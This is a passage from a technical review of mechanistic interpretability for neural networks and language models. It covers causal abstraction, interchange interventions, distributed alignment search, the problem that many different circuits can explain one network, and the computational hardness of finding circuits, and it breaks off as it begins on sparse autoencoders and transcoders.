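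The causal test replaces each head's attention pattern with its program's output while the model runs, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. The head keeps its value and output matrices, so the program explains which tokens the head attends to but not how it uses their information. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by as little as 16% on average, or about 0.15 nats of loss. With programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% when only 5–10% of the heads were replaced.

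Deleting the heads is a harder baseline to beat. Replacing heads with programs gave better perplexity than deleting them at every replacement level in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped little with 30–40% of heads replaced. But deleting the same heads worked almost as well until about half were deleted in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama.

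Hayes and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30–40% of heads. If removing a head doesn't change the result of a test, getting the same result with a program in its place isn't evidence that the program captures the head's role. They suspect that many of the first heads replaced are attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little. Each set also had only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of a few percentage points.

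Programs for a substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%, and those for BERT's heads scored worst overall. BERT attends in both directions, which allows more complicated patterns than attending only to earlier tokens. In GPT-2, the early layers were generally harder to fit, although in principle later layers should be harder for programs that read only the text, because heads there also use information added by earlier layers. The programs' lack of access to that information therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle in GPT-2.

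## Matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

Hayes and colleagues tested their programs by checking how well the model still worked with them in place. A stricter test is to change one step of the program so that its answer changes, then make the corresponding change inside the network. If the network carries out that step, it should produce the program's new answer. Causal abstraction is the theory of such matches between a network and a simpler algorithm.

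### Swapping one variable

The theory's standard example, which appears in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if the two pairs are both equal or both unequal:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

An obvious algorithm compares each pair and then compares the results. As a causal graph, which shows what each variable directly depends on, it looks like this:

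```
x1    x2        x3    x4
  \  /            \  /
   B1              B2
      \          /
         answer
```

$B_1$ records whether $x_1 = x_2$, and $B_2$ records whether $x_3 = x_4$. The answer is true if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small hand-built network for this task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If every object is 0 or 1, its first layer has four neurons:

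$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

The sum $d_1 = n_1+n_2$ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 otherwise, and $d_2 = n_3+n_4$ does the same for the second pair. The later layers compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(|d_1-d_2| - 0.99(d_1+d_2))$, which is 0 (meaning "true") if $d_1=d_2$ and 0.01 otherwise.

An interchange intervention applies the same patch to the algorithm and the network. It reruns a "base" input with one variable set to its value from a "source" input. We can do this for $B_1$ in the algorithm and for the first two neurons in the network:

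| Input | Neurons | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 0, 1, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | false | true | false | false |
| Source: 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | true | false | false | false |
| Base with $B_1$ from source | (0, 0, 0, 0) | true | true | true | true |

Neither input on its own gives "true", so the match in the last row is good evidence that the first two neurons carry $B_1$. If we had guessed $n_1$ and $n_3$ instead, the swap would have produced (0, 0, 1, 0) and the answer "false", which contradicts the algorithm.

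Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two internal variables and four possible inputs. Any input can be the base and any can be the source, so there are 16 swaps for each variable and 32 in total. The network gives the correct output for all four inputs but fails six swaps, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. One training update on a failed swap raises this to 100% without changing the network's outputs for the four original inputs. Gupta and colleagues later trained their benchmark models this way.

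Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a related test in which the intervention should leave performance unchanged. It replaces activations with those from a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, then checks whether the network still performs as well. In the example, an unequal first pair can give $(n_1, n_2)$ = (1, 0) or (0, 1). If only $B_1$ matters, swapping them should not affect the answer, and it doesn't, because $d_1$ is 1 in both cases.

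### From neurons to directions

An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if every variable has its own group of neurons, no two groups overlap, and a function reads each variable's value from its group. Together, these functions form a translation $\tau$ from the network's state to the algorithm's state. The translation also has to hold under interventions:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

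Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$ on whole groups of neurons, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. In the hand-built network, the group for $B_1$ consists of $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the function checks whether their values are equal. Neurons that belong to no variable can stay unused.

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier work found no constructive abstraction in a network trained on hierarchical equality, but did find one after rotating the activations. In this kind of abstraction, called a distributed abstraction, an invertible function called the alignment map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, and each variable gets its own group of coordinates instead of neurons.

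Suppose that two neurons store $B_1$ along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and $B_2$ along (−0.71, 0.71), with a strength of +1 for true and −1 for false:

| State | Neurons | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $B_1$ false, $B_2$ true | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Source: $B_1$ true, $B_2$ false | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Base with first neuron from source | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Base with first rotated coordinate from source | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |

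Swapping the first neuron changes both variables, and swapping the second changes neither. Swapping the first rotated coordinate changes only $B_1$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, the network continues its run from

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big]$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the variable's coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the IIA on new swaps. They originally had to choose the number of coordinates by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it and applied this to the language model Alpaca.

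A high IIA does not establish what a variable represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports perfect alignments for two relations, equality between objects and entailment between words. The entailment variable could be split further into parts that represented the individual words, while the equality variable did not split this way. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the network may never have stored the entailment relation at that point.

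*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that constructive and distributed abstraction are both special cases of one definition in category theory, the mathematics behind compositional interpretability. None of these definitions guarantees that only one algorithm matches a given network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds many matching algorithms for a tiny network that computes XOR.

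### What happens if any map is allowed

The definition of distributed abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, not only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the definition trivial, because every algorithm for a task is then a distributed abstraction of every network that meets five conditions. The theorem covers interventions whose values come from running other inputs, as in an interchange intervention.

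1. **The inputs are countable.** We could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. **No layer loses information about the input.** Different inputs always give different activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
3. **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each answer, some activation vector makes the later layers give it the highest score, without a tie. A language model could have tokens that never win, but this seems to be rare.
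4. **The algorithm fits inside the network.** Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that respects the causal graph, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
5. **The network solves the task.** It gives the same answer as the algorithm on every ordinary input.

The hand-built network violates the second condition, because the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four neurons to zero. This rules out some false explanations of the network. For example, when every object is 0 or 1, the algorithm $(x_1=x_3)=(x_2=x_4)$ always gives the same answers as the original. But no alignment map could match the variable $x_1=x_3$ to the first layer, because inputs with different values of this variable can have identical activations there.

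For networks that keep all the information about the input, the proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm has one internal variable and the layer has two coordinates, one for the variable and one spare. We number the inputs, and the map sends the activations for input $n$ to $(n, n)$. Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can read any variable from the first one.

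Next, we take the variable from input 7 and put it into input 3. The result is the code (7, 3), which no input produces, so we can still choose which activation vector it stands for. We choose an unused vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after this swap. The third condition ensures that such vectors exist. There are always unused ones left, because there are only countably many swaps but uncountably many vectors that lead to a given answer. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

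Every swap now gives the right answer because we put the algorithm's answers into the map. The network only has to turn the chosen vectors into those answers, so perfect IIA doesn't show how it normally computes them.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The proof shows that a map exists, but its lookup table could be infinitely long. Sutter and colleagues tested which maps they could learn in practice. They trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with each object represented by four numbers, and compared three kinds of map. The identity map assigns variables to individual neurons, the linear map is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and the non-linear map is an invertible neural network.

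The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the IIA for the equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the earlier layers store these variables. But with non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared.

IIA stayed around 50% under all three maps for the algorithm that copies $x_1$ into a variable and computes everything else in one step. Further experiments suggested that the layers still contained $x_1$, so the invertible network was probably too small to find the right map.

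The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not cover this case, because its fifth condition requires a network that solves the task. The maps must have learned much of the task themselves. They translate activations in both directions, so they can compute an answer and then write activations that make the network output it.

Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in language models, using a task called indirect object identification. After "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", the model should answer "Ana". The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

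Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% with random weights. The two smallest models had a lower IIA after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of these two models became concentrated in a few directions late in training, which made the information harder to extract.

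The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA from the start, whereas the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. This favours linear maps, but their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Linear maps can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while powerful maps can find variables that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

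### Which maps are reasonable?

One reply, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves, is that the theorem does not establish whether anyone can learn the map from limited data or whether it will work on new inputs. When they trained a map for indirect object identification on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. The maps did work on new examples with familiar names, so an ordinary test set that reuses those names would not reveal the failure.

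Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a computation is just a sequence of states, then almost any physical object performs almost any computation, since we can pair the object's states with those of the program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations, including under changes that never happen. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but Sutter's theorem shows that it is still too weak if we can define the parts however we like.

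A small circuit illustrates the problem. Let $D_1$ record whether $x_1=x_2$, let $D_2$ compute the whole answer from all four inputs, and let the output copy $D_2$. Define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and define $B_2$ as true when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. Under these definitions, the circuit follows the original algorithm, although it has no separate part that compares $x_3$ with $x_4$. To set $B_1$ to false, we have to fix $D_1$ at false and also rewire $D_2$ so that it depends only on $x_3$ and $x_4$.

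Geiger and colleagues accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation specifies exactly how to control it. They deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows, but a translation made up to fit the known cases supports no such prediction. They add that Sutter's team found the required maps very hard to learn, but this was true mainly of the algorithm that copies $x_1$, and the other maps were very easy to learn.

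Testing a map on new kinds of input is therefore a principled requirement, but it isn't sufficient. A powerful map that learns the task in general would succeed on new inputs even if the network had random weights, so we also have to limit what the map can compute.

The best argument for linear maps is that a rotation cannot compare two objects, so if swapping a rotated coordinate has the right effect, the network must do the comparing, before or after the swap. Current evidence also suggests that considering only linear maps misses little. Researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. A rotation can isolate even the circles and curves found in large language models.

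But linearity is only a rule of thumb, and some non-linear maps may be harmless. A more direct safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the IIA is just as high there, the result is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, clarify which non-linear changes are harmless. They start with a correct abstraction in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. The abstraction remains correct if we apply any invertible function within each block and then reorder the coordinates, provided we keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable. This is the largest class of changes that preserves every abstraction built on those blocks.

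Mixing the blocks can break an abstraction. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two binary variables in separate blocks, and that we rewrite them as

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means setting $y_1$ to whatever value $y_2$ has, so it is no longer a matter of fixing one coordinate. The definition of $B_2$ in the circuit above has the same fault, since it mixes $D_1$ and $D_2$.

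Zaghw and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial data and transferred edits of whole blocks from one autoencoder to four others. The edited outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. But they excluded six other autoencoders that reconstructed the data poorly, and the autoencoders' design matched the process that generated the data. The theorem also assumes that the original abstraction is correct, so we cannot use it to check whether a block found by DAS carries the variable we think it does.

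### Activations that no input produces

Even a swap with a simple map can put a network into a state it never enters by itself. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that some swaps have this effect unless the normal activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measure departures from normal activations in three common methods, including the version of DAS that *Interpretability at Scale* introduced.

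The departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit with three ReLU neurons that answers "A" if any of them is active and "B" otherwise. Each class has two possible inputs. To turn a B into an A, they added the average difference between the two classes to its activations:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Answer |
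|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works both times, but for the first B it works through neuron 3, which no normal input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the shift had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising an A. The unusual activation might also have side effects in untested contexts.

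As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of normal activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to normal without reducing the IIA. In an artificial task, the penalty also produced maps that worked better on classes outside the training data. However, the penalty does not distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

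Requiring activations to stay close to normal ones would not rule out Sutter's construction either. Its map sends mixed codes to activations that no input produces, but in a continuous network, some of these lie right next to a normal activation and give the same answer as it does. The restriction on what the map can compute is therefore still necessary.

### Where an abstraction holds

Most real results have an IIA between chance and 100%, and this average does not show which inputs cause the failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) draw a graph in which every input is a point. They connect two inputs if swapping the variable works in both directions, and they look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

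They first fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o$ is a simple true-or-false comparison. DAS seemed to find the final answer at an early point in the network, with an IIA of about 78%. For most inputs in the largest group, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, which makes the answer the same as $o_3$, so the network had probably stored only $o_3$ at that point. This suggested "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a separate variable, and repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula. The result also counted against the equivalent formula "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)".

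In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B answered a question about one of ten similar statements, such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the statement's position in the list and then looks up the name there. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one but failed for those in between, as earlier researchers had found by hand. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could predict which new inputs belonged to the group where the hypothesis worked, and IIA was 98% among the inputs it selected. Without this check, the method could make any hypothesis look good by discarding the inputs where it fails.

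The last case shows that a high IIA within a group can mean little. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, although it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two cities with the same language should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would pass this test. Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that the subspace represents the language, and most of those failed.

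## How many explanations fit one small network

A match between an algorithm and a network is weaker evidence if other algorithms match just as well. Nobody can check all the candidates for a large model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They asked whether a network's explanation is identifiable, a statistical term meaning that the evidence leaves only one possibility. Their main example is a tiny MLP trained on XOR, and none of these networks are transformers.

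### Circuits first or algorithms first

Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. They can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself and then work out what its neurons compute. Or they can propose an algorithm and then search the network for the algorithm's variables, as in causal abstraction.

Méloux and colleagues first searched a small network for circuits and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

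A made-up example shows how the same neurons can fit two formulas. Suppose two neurons in a second hidden layer have these activations, and the network answers "true" if they add up to more than 2:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |

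To read a neuron as true or false, we have to choose a threshold. If anything above 0.5 counts as true, the first neuron computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$", the second computes "not both", and the network combines them with "and":

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land \lnot(x_1 \land x_2)$$

If the threshold is 1.5, the first neuron is true only for the input (1, 0) and the second only for (0, 1). The network now seems to combine them with "or":

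$$(x_1 \land \lnot x_2) \lor (\lnot x_1 \land x_2)$$

Both formulas always give the right answer, but they disagree about what each neuron computes and how the network combines the two.

Interventions can distinguish the two formulas. If we take the first neuron's value from one input and the second neuron's value from another, there are 16 combinations. The first formula predicts the network's answer for 12 of them and the second for 14, so neither describes the network perfectly.

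Starting with an algorithm does not guarantee a unique explanation either, even though the explanation must pass this kind of test. Méloux and colleagues tried just two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 minimal mappings from the algorithms' variables to parts of the network, each with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. It fell when one network learned several tasks together, probably because fewer neurons were free to support alternatives. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits, so the problem is not limited to logic functions.

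### Useful explanations and simple ones

On the pragmatic view of explanation, several explanations can be good as long as they support prediction and control. This works if they predict the same result for the intervention someone wants to make. In the example above, setting the first neuron to 0 makes it false under both thresholds. The first formula then predicts that the output is always "false", while the second predicts "true" for the input (0, 1). The network outputs "false", so the second formula's prediction is wrong for this edit.

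Another possible solution is to prefer the simplest explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal". In its toy network, six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The network combines their outputs with XOR, and everything cancels except $x_2$.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
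|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 always output $x_2$, and five of these are subset-minimal. Only the strictest requirement leaves one circuit, and even that requirement would leave a tie if the network had a second copy of component 1. Counting components also does not show which formula best describes a circuit.

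### When two explanations are equivalent

Some of the listed explanations may look different but be equivalent, just as changing a head's weights may leave its outputs the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this rule, the two XOR formulas are different if we have to read each variable from its own neuron. For example, a network's first neuron might be 1 when $x_1$ or $x_2$ is true and 0 otherwise. This neuron fits the first formula but cannot fit the second, which needs different values for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

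Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test called congruity. It compares two networks without requiring anyone to know what algorithm either one uses:

1. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
2. They measure how well a linear map translates the activations of one variant into those of another.
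3. They check whether variants of the same network are closer to each other than to variants of the other network.

Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side. If variants of the same network are closer in $s$ comparisons over $n$ rounds, then

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two networks are indistinguishable, about half of the $2n$ comparisons go each way, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

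Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count its numbers, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects broader similarities.

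They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high.

The method addresses the problem Méloux and colleagues raised by comparing whole sets of implementations instead of single circuits. But it needs a circuit at the start to determine which components can change, and the XOR network has 85 to choose from. Congruity also compares networks, so it cannot determine which of two formulas describes a particular network.

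### Circuits in language models

A large pretrained model can also have more than one good circuit for a task, so the XOR result may matter beyond small networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, penalising any overlap with circuits they had already found. Two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges each gave the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. In 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

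The smallest circuit found had just three edges and chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The full model could do without any one of these edges, keeping an accuracy of at least 99.8%, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If each edge adds a small contribution to the answer, the number of subsets grows much faster than the number of noticeably different totals. For example, 30 edges have over a billion subsets. If each edge contributes between 0 and 1, and we can only distinguish totals that differ by 0.01, there are only about 3,000 distinguishable totals. Many very different subsets must therefore have almost the same effect. The argument assumes that contributions roughly add up, which is less plausible for long paths through many non-linear layers.

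Part of the variety comes from a lenient test, since a circuit only has to give one name a higher probability than the other. Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for all tokens. The two least similar circuits then shared 34% of their combined edges, up from 6%. A stricter test narrows the choice considerably but still allows more than one circuit.

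Different circuits can also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits looked different, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens also worked.

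To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling memorised pairs. The tests correctly separated the two mechanisms, so the copying result is good evidence that a search can return different samples from a set of equivalent circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports the opposite for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices researchers must make, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, and the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). About 48% of the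 circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones.

The circuits in Mahale's study only had to pass a threshold on one of four measures, and a third of them had just ten edges. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from circuits that perform the task badly rather than from competing good explanations. Even so, two competent researchers could use reasonable settings and report contradictory results.

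### Every subset of twelve neurons

The same question arises on a smaller scale in studies of neurons. In an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", and removing 18 related neurons changes the answer to "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 are necessary or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

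*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied similar questions in smaller Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, which requires identifying first Simba and then Scar. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba".

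Copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer for most questions, while copying 12 random neurons never did. Usually a few were enough. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with separate subsets that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
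| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer's logit was less than 4 above the alternative's, but for only 4 of the 13 questions with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

Confidence should matter because the neurons' effects roughly added up. If each of the 12 neurons shifts the gap by 0.5, overcoming a gap of 2.5 takes six neurons, so either half of the group can do it. Overcoming a gap of 4 takes nine, and any two sets of nine share at least six neurons. The same group can therefore look unique on one question and replaceable on another, even if its neurons do the same thing on both.

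The type of ablation mattered even more in a separate experiment, in which Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap between the two answers by 27%. On eight of the ten questions, separate subsets could each produce at least half of this effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with their averages or with values from other questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons probably supplied a constant signal that the model needed, rather than information about a particular city. Zero ablation alone would have suggested many alternative explanations of how the model recalls capitals, even though there was no evidence that any of these neurons stored them.

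In the two-step questions, by contrast, values from other questions also disrupted the answer. Even there, separate subsets could be stages of one mechanism rather than rival explanations. Yavuz also changed activations only at the last token and considered only the 12 selected neurons, so the model may have other alternatives.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit because their networks were tiny. A network with 30 neurons has about a billion subsets of neurons, and one with 60 has about a billion billion. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid searching every subset. They studied MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate component.

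For many kinds of circuit, no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless widely held conjectures in computer science are false. One basic problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output by itself. If the circuit only has to work on one known input, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is quick to check by running it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, even checking it is hard, and the problem belongs to a class called $\Sigma_2^p$ that researchers believe is harder still.

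| What to find | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that works by itself | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| The number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A quasi-minimal circuit | fast | unknown |

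Problems in #P involve counting solutions, and researchers believe the hardest of them are harder than NP-complete problems. Even counting a network's possible explanations, without listing them, is therefore generally infeasible.

Searching for small circuits stays hard even when a network has few layers. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail or run slowly on rare occasions. The same limits apply to finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate or patch.

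A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find for one input. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so if we remove neurons in a fixed order, at some point removing a neuron must make the output wrong. Binary search finds such a neuron in about ten tests for a network with 1,000 neurons. This neuron is essential to the circuit, but the others in it may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods often produce circuits like this, which would explain why the circuits they find can look convincing and still contain unnecessary parts.

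These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every possible network, including networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Having many working circuits could also make one easier to find, but it makes that circuit less informative about the network.

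Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest working circuit by finding blocking sets, groups of components from which every working circuit contains at least one. Given all the blocking sets, the smallest set with a member of each is the smallest working circuit, provided that adding components never breaks a circuit. For example, if the blocking sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4}, the smallest such set is {2, 4}. Finding this set is an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often do it quickly.

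Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets of up to three components to calculate a lower limit on the size of any working circuit in four small image classifiers. In some runs, a simpler method that removes one component at a time found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit works.

They also used verification software to prove that circuits stay close to the full network under every small change to an input. Circuits found by ordinary methods, which test only sampled inputs, passed this check in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. The verified circuits were only slightly larger on average, but finding one took between three and fifty minutes instead of less than a second. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models, so they cannot yet provide the same guarantee for a circuit in a large language model.

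## Replacement networks for large language models

Many explanations of large language models describe a replacement network, which is a sparse network trained to imitate part of the model. Researchers work out what the replacement's units respond to and treat the result as an explanation of the model. They do this because many of the model's own neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In an early success, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. But replacement networks only approximate the model, which limits how faithful the explanations can be.

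### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder copies a residual-stream vector $h$ by passing it through a layer that is much wider than the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h$$

A transcoder has the same form but its own weights, and it copies the output of an MLP:

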